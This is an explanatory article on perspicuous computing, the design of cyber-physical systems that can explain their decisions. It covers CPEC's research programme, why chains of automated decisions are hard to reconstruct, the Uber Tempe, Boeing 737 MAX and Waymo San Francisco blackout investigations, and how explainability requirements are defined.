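# Perspicuous computing: designing cyber-physical systems that can explain their decisions

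## What perspicuous computing means and where the idea comes from

Perspicuous computing is a proposal to build computer-controlled cars, homes, factories and power grids that can account for what they do. "Perspicuous" is a rare English adjective for something clearly expressed and easy to understand. The Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), in Saarbrücken and Dresden, prints a dictionary entry on its home page that includes a second sense, "able to give an account", which is closer to the technical use.

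Holger Hermanns, a computer scientist at Saarland University who works on software verification, gave the founding statement of perspicuous computing in a lecture, *Towards a Science of Perspicuous Computing* (Hermanns, 2019). He argued that present systems calculate results and pass them on, but have no built-in way to explain how they reached them. In his view, it is "virtually impossible" to give a scientifically well-founded answer when someone asks for the exact reasons behind an automated decision, and harder still to say who is accountable when, for instance, a modern car's exhaust treatment malfunctions.

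This is a diagnosis rather than a measurement, and it is too strong if taken literally. Cars do store error messages, and investigators do find causes. *New Collaborative Research Center*, Saarland Informatics Campus' press release on CPEC's founding, acknowledges that experts could name a cause within weeks after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. But weeks of expert work are a poor substitute for a direct answer, and in the same release Hermanns complains that error messages in ordinary cars baffle even the specialists in garages. The data often exist but there is no way to get from them to the reasons, and Hermanns claims that designers have to provide one deliberately.

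### The basic vocabulary

Researchers still disagree about terminology. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds no universally applicable definition of an explainable system or guide for developing one. A few terms are nevertheless stable enough to use.

A *cyber-physical system* is one in which software senses and controls physical processes. Leue and colleagues use the example of a smart coffee machine, which takes orders from a phone, reads its sensors, and heats and pours. Even this simple device mixes two kinds of process, since an order arrives at one instant while the water in the tank rises and falls continuously. Larger systems are harder to handle because their parts can be distributed, mobile and changing. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) lists communication between such parts as a defining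 feature, and notes that a system's membership can change while it runs, as cars move or as producers and consumers join and leave a power grid.

A *decision cascade* is a chain in which one automated decision changes the conditions for the next. For example, the electricity price rises on a winter evening, so a home battery starts to discharge. The home's energy manager detects that the battery is low, so it postpones charging the car and turns down the heat pump. At seven the next morning, the bedroom is cold and the car doesn't have enough charge to reach the office. Every device worked as its maker intended, but none of them alone can explain the outcome to the owner.

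The *trace* of that night is the time-ordered record of inputs, states and outputs, from the price signal in the evening to the moment the owner unplugs the car.

A pedestrian crossing can illustrate the next three terms. A *model* is a mathematical description of what a system can do, often a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. At the crossing, the light for cars shows green, amber or red and the light for pedestrians shows "walk" or "wait", which makes six states. The model lists which states can follow each state and how pressing the button affects the move. The *specification* describes the behaviour the designer wants. Here, pedestrians must never have "walk" while cars have green or amber, which rules out two of the six states. A specification need not look mathematical. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) starts from short scenarios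 in near-ordinary English, with a "given" for the situation, a "when" for the trigger and a "then" for the result. It derives explanations from the same scenarios that serve as tests.

*Verification* checks whether the model satisfies the specification. In model checking, one form of verification, an algorithm examines the possible runs of the model. For the crossing, it can start from the initial state, follow every possible move, and see whether it ever reaches a forbidden state. If a programmer has let a second press of the button cancel the waiting time, the algorithm finds a run in which somebody presses, the cars get amber, somebody presses again, and the pedestrians get "walk" too early. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey by members of CPEC, describes two kinds of justification that such algorithms can supply. If the specification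 fails, the output is a counterexample trace like this one. If it holds, the output can be a certificate that an independent program can check, such as a property that is true at the start and that every move preserves. Both results apply only to the model, so they don't account for a lamp burning out on the street unless the designer included that possibility.

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs one can observe but whose inner workings one cannot. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*, Hermanns and Steffen give the example of an electric bicycle, whose owner cannot know what the charger's software does to the battery and could not tell if it began to charge less well once the warranty had run out. Complexity is only part of the problem. In *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount*, Saarland Informatics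 Campus' press release on CPEC's second funding period, Hermanns says the box is closed partly because its contents are the manufacturer's intellectual property. Better design can help with complexity but cannot make an unwilling manufacturer disclose its software, so Hermanns also argues for a legal right to inspect the software in the things people own.

### Explication and explanation

Verification shows that the crossing violates its specification but does not by itself explain what caused the violation, and Baier and colleagues build their survey on this distinction. The counterexample above has only four or five steps, so a reader can find the cause by inspection. A trace from a car may have many thousands of entries, nearly all of them irrelevant to the failure, and explaining the failure requires a way to pick out the entries that mattered. For the crossing, the test is to replay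 the run without the second press. The conflict disappears, so the second press was a cause of it.

A computed cause of this sort is an *explication*, a formal account of behaviour that a system or an analysis tool produces. An *explanation* presents information so that a given group of people understands the matter. CPEC's research plan depends on turning explications into explanations. According to the German Research Foundation (DFG) project record, *TRR 248*, formal methods are meant to produce the mathematical explications, and visualisation, language processing and research on human-computer interaction are meant to turn them into something people can use.

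An example in Greenyer and colleagues shows why the conversion is a separate task. A navigation system takes the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received an accident report by radio, but the driver cannot see the reason. An engineer could find it in the message log. The log is useless to the average driver, who would immediately understand an accident symbol on the map. The log and the symbol represent the same information differently. An explication can therefore be correct and still explain nothing to the person who asked. A working group at the seminar behind that report formalised this dependence on the audience in a characterisation of explainable systems. A message that satisfies the driver but has no connection with what the software computed is arguably worse than a correct one the driver cannot understand.

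A useful explanation depends as much on when somebody asks for it as on who asks. CPEC divides the life of a system into *design time*, when engineers build it, *run time*, when it operates, and *inspection time*, when engineers examine it after a failure or to improve it. At inspection time the effect has already happened, so the analyst works backward from the cold bedroom or the crash to what produced it. At design time there is no effect yet, so the engineer works forward through the contingencies to see which events or components could influence the outcome. Baier and colleagues call this match between direction and phase loose. Run time adds a time limit that the other phases mostly lack, because a driver who has to take over the wheel needs the reason early enough to act on it.

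### From Dagstuhl and Prague to a research centre

Funding was already in place when Hermanns gave his lecture. Saarland University's *Perspicuous Computing in focus of new CRC* (2018) announced on 26 November that the DFG was setting up a collaborative research centre on the subject. The 2019 lectures are therefore best read as the opening statement of a funded programme, with the slightly sweeping tone typical of such statements.

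The earlier of the two comes from a seminar of the German Society for Informatics (GI) at Schloss Dagstuhl from 6 to 11 January 2019. Its organisers had noticed that people in requirements engineering, formal methods, control engineering, robotics and several other fields were all working on systems that can explain their behaviour, with little contact between them, and they wanted to start a common research community. They asked why a system responded in a particular way, how it will react to a certain input, how a user can get it to reach a certain goal, and how an engineer can reproduce a failure. Hermanns presented his thesis there in a keynote. The published abstract cites the diesel emissions scandal and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as cases of the same loss of understanding.

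Hermanns gave the better-known version in Prague on 7 April 2019, at a workshop called CREST ("Causation, Responsibility, and Explanations in Science and Technology"). The workshop call, preserved as CPS-VO's *CREST@ETAPS 2019* (2019), opens with blackouts, aeroplane crashes and failing medical devices, and attributes many of them to component failures and to interactions between subsystems that nobody anticipated during design and testing. Hermanns also shared practical experience of using model checking, model-based testing and run-time verification to uncover software problems in cars with combustion engines.

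CPEC started work in January 2019, with about eleven million euros to fund 15 subprojects over four years. Saarland University and TU Dresden run it with partners including the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Its projects fall into three groups. "Analyse & Explicate" develops algorithms to identify causes and effects. "Construct" studies how to build systems whose behaviour stays understandable, and its projects include programming languages with built-in monitoring and ways to plan actions quickly at run time. "Explain & Interact" brings in visualisation, natural language, psychology and law. One of its projects designs safe handovers from human to machine where the two share control, and another studies how automated systems should communicate with the people who oversee them, for example in drone control centres.

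This last group is now the largest, with six of the 14 main research projects. The five projects that ended with the first funding period were all technical, on subjects such as probabilistic causation and program analysis. The shift was deliberate, as CPEC (2022) announced a "societal dimension" when the DFG extended the centre for 2023 to 2026 with about 13 million euros. The centre's new principal investigators included a psychologist and a legal scholar.

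In November 2026 the DFG approved a third funding period. TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) reports that it provides about 13 million euros for 2027 to 2030 and is the last, because the DFG supports a centre of this kind for at most twelve years. This brings the total to roughly 37 million euros, for a group that has grown to about a hundred researchers. Raimund Dachselt of TU Dresden, a visualisation expert who took over from Hermanns as spokesperson in January 2025, emphasises control when he describes the aim. He says people should be able to recognise why a system reached a decision and what follows from it, and then intervene effectively if they need to.

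### A whole system, not a single model

Most readers will know the demand for explanations from machine learning, where the field of *explainable AI* tries to make trained models transparent. Perspicuous computing overlaps with this field, and CPEC has projects on neural networks. But perspicuous computing aims to explain the whole system of sensors, controllers, networks and people.

If a car fails to brake for a cyclist, a technique from explainable AI might show which parts of the camera image led the neural network to its classification. But if the classification was right, the fault may lie in a radar signal that contradicted the camera, in the rule for settling such conflicts, in a message that reached the brake controller late, or in the driver's mistaken belief that the automatic brake was on. An explanation of the network alone would cover none of these. Some related work deliberately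 limits explanations to the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which is about understanding neural networks through their internal structure, counts an explanation as "mechanistic" only if it stays at the level of the model.

A system can also be opaque without any machine learning. Hermanns's favourite example is the diesel affair, which he describes as a software scandal without an AI component. Sometimes a system can be explained without describing its inner workings. In their literature review, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) argue that a self-explaining system should explain its concrete behaviour to its user, and that its inner workings may or may not be relevant to that explanation. A driver using the navigation system, for example, needs to know about the accident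 but not about the routing algorithm.

Researchers wanted programs that could explain themselves before the term "perspicuous computing" existed. Beyer and colleagues date explainable AI to 1994, when researchers used an agent in a flight simulation specifically to generate explanations. They trace the term "self-explainability" to organic computing, the field of self-organising technical systems. They searched for work published after 2000, around the time of IBM's autonomic computing initiative, and retained 105 studies. Only 24 of these describe systems that would explain their behaviour at run time, most of them as concepts or early prototypes.

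To build a system that can explain its decisions, a designer first has to know where chains of automated decisions are hard to reconstruct, because that determines what the system must record. She then decides which questions it must answer and for whom, and specifies the intended behaviour precisely enough for a test to detect departures from it. Before the system leaves the factory, it needs a way to keep records, run-time monitors and a model from which it can derive explanations. After a failure, somebody must find the cause in the recorded run and divide responsibility among the components and the firms that made them, which is harder when a neural network made the decision. The explanations must reach people in a form that helps them, which only experiments with users can establish, and the system must comply with the law on records and explanations.

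## Why chains of automated decisions are hard to reconstruct

Three devices in one house, each from a different maker, are enough to show most of the difficulty. Controller S opens the blinds so that the sun can warm the room, controller T switches the air conditioner off when electricity is expensive, and controller V opens the window when the room is warmer than 27 °C. The room settles at 25 + 3S + 4T °C, where S is 1 when the blinds are open and 0 when they are closed, and T is 1 when the air conditioner is off and 0 when it is running.

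The room is a comfortable 25 degrees with the blinds closed and the air conditioner running. At noon one day, the sun is out and the price is high, so S and T both act. The room warms toward 32 degrees, and V opens the window while nobody is home.

The owner comes back, finds the window open and collects the logs. They show that the blinds opened, the air conditioner stopped and the window opened. They contain no messages between the devices, because the devices affected one another through the air in the room. No log holds the formula that describes how the air behaves, and without it she cannot tell whether the three events are connected.

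### Coupling through the physical world

The house in this example is hypothetical, but *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes the same mechanism in general terms. In its model, a home automation rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. The action can change what a sensor measures directly, by altering a device's setting, or through the environment, as when a heater raises the reading of a thermometer. Two rules can therefore interact even if neither mentions the other's devices. A program that searches the rules for shared variables will miss the connection unless someone has specified that heaters warm thermometers.

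*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes a worse case. A resident leaves and sets the house to "away", which starts the robot vacuum cleaner. A motion sensor detects the vacuum cleaner, and two other apps respond by unlocking the patio door and turning on the lights and heater in the empty house. Each app is safe when tested alone. The paper is about attackers, who could offer such apps on purpose, knowing that a reviewer examining them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

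In *Helion* (2019), 40 users specified the routines they would want at home. They came up with 273 routines, 233 of them different, and the researchers scheduled these into a month of events for each user, 30,518 events in all. Each home averaged about seven routines and 25 events a day. With seven routines, there are 42 ways for one to set off another. Users most often wanted to automate lighting (23 users) and temperature control (21), and other devices' sensors may pick up the resulting changes in light and heat. Three of the 40 wanted the vendor to control their automation, 17 wanted to define all the routines themselves, and 20 preferred a mixture, so many homes would run a combination of rules that no manufacturer has tested.

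These numbers measure only the opportunity for one routine to set off another. The researchers built the event sequences from what people told them about their habits, so the sequences cannot be used to measure how often this happens in an inhabited house.

In *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jha (2021) reviewed 120 articles and found that popular explainable AI techniques usually overlook the context in which a system works, such as weather, vibration or network delay, and represent behaviour over time poorly. Applied to controller V, such a technique would correctly identify the temperature reading as the decisive input, but the owner still wouldn't know why the room was hot.

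### Missing reasons, loose clocks and rival causes

A log can list every event and still omit the reasons for them. If T's log contains only "air conditioner off", the owner cannot tell whether this happened because of the price, because of a fault or because someone used the switch. T had the price in memory when it acted and then discarded it. She can look up the day's tariff afterwards, but the price the supplier published may differ from the one T received. How much a device should keep is a question of recorder design, but nobody can recover from the log what the device did not keep.

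Time stamps also cause trouble. Suppose that on another day the logs show the blinds opening at 12:00, the window opening at 12:40 and the air conditioner switching off at 13:00. If the clocks are right, the explanation is simple. The open blinds warmed the room towards 28 degrees, which was enough to open the window, and the air conditioner switched off twenty minutes after that, too late to contribute.

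Time stamps from two devices show the order of two events only if the stamps are further apart than the clocks can differ. If any two of the clocks here can differ by up to 30 minutes, the blinds still came before the window, because those time stamps are 40 minutes apart. But the stamps for the window and the air conditioner are only 20 minutes apart. If T's clock is half an hour ahead of V's, the air conditioner switched off at 12:30 by V's clock, and its being off helped to heat the room for ten minutes before the window opened. The three log entries are consistent with either order. An electricity meter could settle the question if it recorded both the air conditioner stopping and the window motor starting, because both times would come from a single clock. Half an hour is a large difference for devices that set their clocks over the internet, but the same rule applies to smaller differences,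 and in a car the events whose order matters may be milliseconds apart.

Even perfect clocks and a perfect log would not settle what caused the window to open in the original noon case. At the pedestrian crossing, replaying the run without the second button press was enough to find the cause, but the same test fails in the house. Without S the room settles at 29 degrees, without T it settles at 28, and the window opens in both cases. The test therefore identifies neither controller as a cause, although with neither running the room would have stayed at 25 and the window shut. Each controller was sufficient by itself, so neither was necessary, and each maker can truthfully tell the owner that the window would have opened without its product. A formal definition of cause has to allow for such cases.

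### Systems that change, and code that outsiders cannot read

Repeating the events by opening the blinds, switching off the air conditioner and watching the window is a reliable test only if the system has not changed since. Suppose that V's maker sends out a software update overnight that raises the threshold for opening the window from 27 to 29 degrees. The owner now finds that opening the blinds alone brings the temperature to 28 degrees and switching off the air conditioner alone brings it to 29, neither of which is above the new threshold. The window opens only when she does both, so she concludes that both were necessary, although on the original day either would have been enough.

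A change in a system's membership has a similar effect. Greenyer and colleagues list such changes among the reasons cyber-physical systems are becoming more complex. In the house, for example, a guest might bring a portable heater. The heater adds a term to the formula until the guest takes it away, and the logs of S, T and V would not show that it had been there.

The same list includes systems that learn and keep adapting to their surroundings. Adaptation changes a system much as an update does, but without a version number to identify the change. If V learns from an owner who keeps closing the window by hand, its threshold may rise from 27 to 28.4 over a summer, and anyone repeating the noon run would need the threshold from that day. If the learned part is a neural network, it has many such values, and people cannot easily interpret them even if they have been saved.

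Finally, the code belongs to three different firms. S's maker may know exactly why the blinds opened but has no access to T or V, and the owner cannot access any of the three. An investigator needs all three firms to cooperate, but each has a commercial reason, and perhaps a legal one, to disclose as little as possible.

These obstacles are real, but Hermanns drew a strong conclusion from such difficulties when he called a well-founded answer "virtually impossible". Investigators have since published detailed accounts of several failures in which automated decisions played a part, and his conclusion can be tested against them.

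### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing under computer control, with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, released a preliminary report about nine weeks later. According to the summary of that report in Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), the system detected her six seconds before impact but did not identify her as a person, and it determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. The car did not brake because Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving.

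The NTSB's full account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), took twenty months to complete. It contains a timeline that investigators compiled from the car's records. After the first label, all the labels the driving system gave the pedestrian came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
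|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the left lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
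| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The board could also explain why the predictions were so poor. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that an unknown object would stay put and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each new label the software no longer used the positions that showed this. It never labelled her a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

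By 1.2 seconds before the impact, only braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared could have prevented the collision. The software then withheld braking for one second without warning the operator, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

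The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also examined the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system drove. The two firms considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them.

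This scientifically well-founded account of the exact reasons, detailed to tenths of a second, was possible because the vehicle was a prototype. Uber recorded sensor data, labels, predicted paths and planned actions for development, and it filmed the road and the operator. Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but this was enough for the investigators to check speeds against a second source. The police obtained the operator's viewing records from the streaming companies. The investigators also knew exactly which software version had been running, which mattered because Uber later changed the path prediction and emergency braking.

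But the central data came from Uber, which supplied the dataset and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. One manager from Uber and one from Volvo also belonged to the group that examined the automation. The NTSB could not determine how Herzberg had reached the central reservation or, because of a short communication delay, whether the slowdown had begun before the operator took over. The timeline gives every label but not the features of the laser data that led to it. The board does not assign fault or liability, so the accountability that Hermanns also asked about was outside its task.

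### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

The automated part of the chain was much simpler in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) explains that the aircraft had larger engines than its predecessors, which made it unstable in some rare conditions, and that Boeing compensated with a program called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. According to the Indonesian findings quoted on the web page *Lion Air Flight 610*, MCAS relied on a single such sensor, which made it vulnerable to a wrong reading.

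Most of the events that led to the Lion Air crash happened outside the software. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019) reports that a repair shop in Florida received the sensor for maintenance in 2017, and that mechanics installed it on the left side of the jet the day before the crash. The shop had miscalibrated it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). After take-off, its reading differed by 21 degrees from that of the sensor on the right. The aircraft's data contained both readings, but MCAS acted only on the faulty one. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

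The Indonesian investigators published their final report just under a year later, on 25 October 2019 (World of Aviation, 2019). They had the flight data and voice recorders, which covered the flight from take-off until the recording ended less than twelve minutes later (AirInsight, 2019). They also had recorder data from earlier flights and could trace the sensor back to the repair shop.

The paper records were the weak point. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the investigators could not establish whether anyone had properly tested the sensor after installing it. The same sensor had already made MCAS activate wrongly on the previous day's flight. That crew switched off the automatic trim and landed safely, but did not report the fault, and the next crew knew nothing about it. Bellamy (2019) adds that Boeing's customers had not trained or briefed their pilots on MCAS, so even a careful log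 entry might have described the symptoms without naming their cause.

Investigators therefore took a year to assemble an explanation that others had needed within one night. The flight data recorder already held much of the evidence, but no system on the aircraft used it to warn that the left sensor was wrong and that a program was acting on its readings. On 10 March 2019, more than seven months before the Indonesian report, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. MCAS had again acted on a false reading. Ethiopian investigators issued two interim reports that left open why the sensor on that aircraft had failed.

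### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

Both of those investigations dealt with one vehicle. The failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 involved a power company, the city's traffic lights, hundreds of driverless taxis and the people who supervised them remotely. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to more than 120,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at junctions.

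Waymo published its explanation within three days, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the jams.

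The decisions in this cascade were all of one kind. Each request was a sensible precaution for the car that made it, but it lengthened the queue for all the others. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped well at first and that the trouble built up towards evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's phone line for emergency services, according to a summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car separately.

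Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission both announced that they were looking into the incident. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a commission conference on 9 January. The company claimed that its data on stops were confidential, but changed its mind three weeks later. Its filing of 30 January (Waymo, 2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Requests began to rise well above the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove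 on by itself, and staff had to fetch the rest.

The count of stops existed because the commission had already defined a "stoppage event" for its reporting rules as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Nobody had prepared a record of why the cars stopped. Waymo warned that the 1,593 stops included some due to ordinary traffic, other drivers' behaviour and general congestion, and that only an expert's review of each stop could establish with certainty whether the car had needed remote help. A car at a dark junction in a traffic jam may have had two reasons to stand still, each sufficient on its own. The commission's judge had also asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations.

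The city assembled its own account from emergency calls, dispatch records and reports by transit operators. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which followed on 13 February, counts 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold.

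Waymo's and the city's accounts match in outline but differ in the details. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city found at least four incidents. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The city believes its figures are too low because its staff put their duties before paperwork, and it concedes that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo's detailed reports to the commission would help, but the company says they are confidential, so the city cannot see where each car stopped or for how long.

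Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by PG&E, investigated the start of the chain separately. Its *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event December 20, 2025 Direct Cause Evaluation* (2026) appeared on 5 May, four and a half months after the fire. It identifies the most likely direct cause as an electrical breakdown across the surface of an insulating board in a switchgear cubicle. The fire had destroyed most of the board, so the engineers inferred the cause from photographs taken in November, wear on the circuit breaker that was previously in the cubicle, and similar damage to boards elsewhere in the substation.

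The engineers' best evidence was digital records from protective relays, which showed that the fault began between two of the three electrical phases about half a cycle, or eight milliseconds, before it reached the third phase and the ground. This helped them narrow down where the fault had started. They could determine the order of events at a scale of milliseconds because somebody had installed equipment for that purpose, whereas in the house an uncertainty of 30 minutes hid the order of two events.

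Exponent also found an automatic rule that may have contributed. The cubicle had a heater to prevent damp, which ran only when both circuit breakers in that cell were open. One was open and one was closed, so the heater was probably off during a spell of warm, wet weather after two cold weeks, when moisture could condense on the board. The breaker's position could therefore have affected the board through damp air, without any message passing between them. Exponent considers its conclusion more likely than not and is still studying the root cause, which PG&E defines as the underlying reason that management could have acted on. Waymo dates the first dark traffic lights to noon, but the fault at the substation occurred at 1:04 p.m. An earlier, unrelated outage or imprecise times could explain the difference.

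### How far "virtually impossible" holds

Investigators found out why Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path, and they traced a bad reading in a Boeing cockpit to a workshop on another continent. Neither system was built to explain itself, so the claim is wrong if read literally.

Public bodies and companies spent months investigating all three failures because each had killed people or paralysed part of a city. Few people can count on such an investigation. The woman with the open window, for example, has no safety board to turn to and no power to demand data from three manufacturers. Even the investigators relied mostly on records made for another purpose, such as Uber's software development, and questions that nobody had foreseen, such as why Waymo's cars stopped, are still unanswered. We also can't infer from these three cases how often reconstruction succeeds, since failures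 that nobody could explain, or thought worth explaining, rarely lead to a public report.

The difficulty of reconstructing a chain of decisions seems to depend more on the number of owners than on the sophistication of the software. Tempe had the most complicated program but also the most exact explanation, because one company held nearly all the data and gave it to the investigators. In San Francisco the individual decisions were simple, but the evidence was split among a utility, a taxi company, a regulator and several city departments, and nobody outside Waymo can yet work out how many of the 1,593 stops the dark traffic lights caused. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect from the house example.

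Hermanns' thesis would be more defensible if it said that a well-founded answer is possible for a serious failure when the right records exist and somebody can compel or persuade their owners to release them, but that the answer usually comes too late for the people who have to act. His original wording is close to the truth for everyday failures that involve more than one manufacturer's products. He was also right that accountability is even harder to establish. The NTSB leaves it to others to determine fault, and San Francisco told the commission that preparing for the next emergency mattered more than precise attribution.

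## Deciding what the system must explain, and to whom

The investigators of the Uber, Boeing and Waymo failures had to look for answers in records that engineers had mostly made for other purposes. A designer can avoid some of that trouble by working out beforehand who will ask questions about the system and what they will ask. The requirement "the system shall be explainable" is too vague for an engineer to build to or an assessor to check.

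### Two definitions and a detour

A working group at the 2019 Dagstuhl seminar proposed two definitions, which Greenyer and colleagues published in their report:

1. A representation E of some information is an *explanation* of X for a group G exactly when processing E makes any representative member of G understand X.
2. A system is *explainable* by a means M, with respect to X and G, exactly when M can produce an E that is an explanation of X for G.

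X is the explanandum, the thing to be explained. A representative member of the group has the knowledge and abilities typical of that group, so one driver who cannot read maps does not rule out a symbol that other drivers understand.

In the group's example, the navigation detour described earlier, engineers can learn the reason for the detour from the message log, and average drivers can learn it from an accident symbol. Here X is the reason for the detour, and the information is that there has been an accident on the motorway. If the manufacturer removed the symbol and kept the log, the system would still be explainable to engineers but not to drivers, even though it planned routes as before.

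The means M can be something other than the system itself. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, argue for the same definitions at greater length and count human experts and printed manuals as possible means. For example, a manual can explain whether the driver can force the route to stay on the motorway, because engineers know that before they sell the car.

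This makes the second definition very broad. Under it, Uber's test car was explainable to safety investigators, although the explanation took twenty months and relied on the NTSB and Uber's own data. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) narrowed the definition by adding a context in which the explanation has to work, which can include a time limit. For example, a paragraph about the accident may be fine for a driver in a car park but useless to one 300 metres from the exit.

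The first definition requires more than satisfying the user. If the map displayed an accident symbol whenever a route seemed odd, whatever the real reason, drivers would be satisfied, but Bohlender and Köhl would not call the symbol an explanation, because it carries no information about the routing. They also distinguish understanding from the feeling of having understood.

Leue and colleagues later relaxed one part of the definition. They require only that an explanation contribute to understanding, since people often need several exchanges before they grasp something. This is more realistic, but almost any message contributes a little, so they also require that the contribution be measurable and the information provably correct.

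### Explainability as a quality requirement

Engineers distinguish what a system does from how well it does it. Requirements of the second kind, such as speed, security and ease of use, are called non-functional or quality requirements. Köhl and colleagues classify explainability as one of these, with the long-term aim of a standard procedure for certifying it. Quality requirements often conflict, so the designer has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

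Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 publications, discussed their findings with experts, and listed 57 qualities that explainability may affect. It improves some qualities and harms others. Explanations help developers find bugs, but they raise development costs and can expose trade secrets. For other qualities, the effect can be good or bad. Explaining a security mechanism can help users behave more safely, but it can also show attackers what to target. An explanation can help a user decide sooner, or take up time she does not have. In a system that must react within milliseconds, the extra computing and logging may itself be a problem.

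The catalogue gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so a designer can use it as a checklist but not to calculate trade-offs. According to *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), Köhl and colleagues suggest drawing the conflicts as a graph, with qualities as nodes and links showing whether one quality helps or harms another.

The designer also needs a list of the people who will want explanations. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes users, developers, deployers, regulators and parties affected by a system's decisions. It draws on more than a hundred publications to list nearly thirty things that these groups want, such as usability for users, verification for developers and accountability for regulators. Most of the publications claim that explanations would help to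 provide these things, but few tested the claim. Langer and colleagues also used common sense to decide which groups want some of them.

This scheme has no separate class for insurers or courts. IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency described in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), uses groups that suit accidents better: end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. It has a scale for each group. The scale for end users runs from 0 (no transparency) through 1 (general information about how the system works) and 3 (answers to "why?" questions about particular cases) to 5 (continuous explanation that adapts). An assessor can apply such a scale quickly, but it grades what the system offers, so a system could reach level 3 with answers that its users do not understand.

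### Requirements that somebody can check

If a driver expects an understandable reason for a detour, *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* recommends that analysts turn that expectation into a requirement. This is hard because, as *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) points out, such a requirement must be verifiable even though it describes communication with people.

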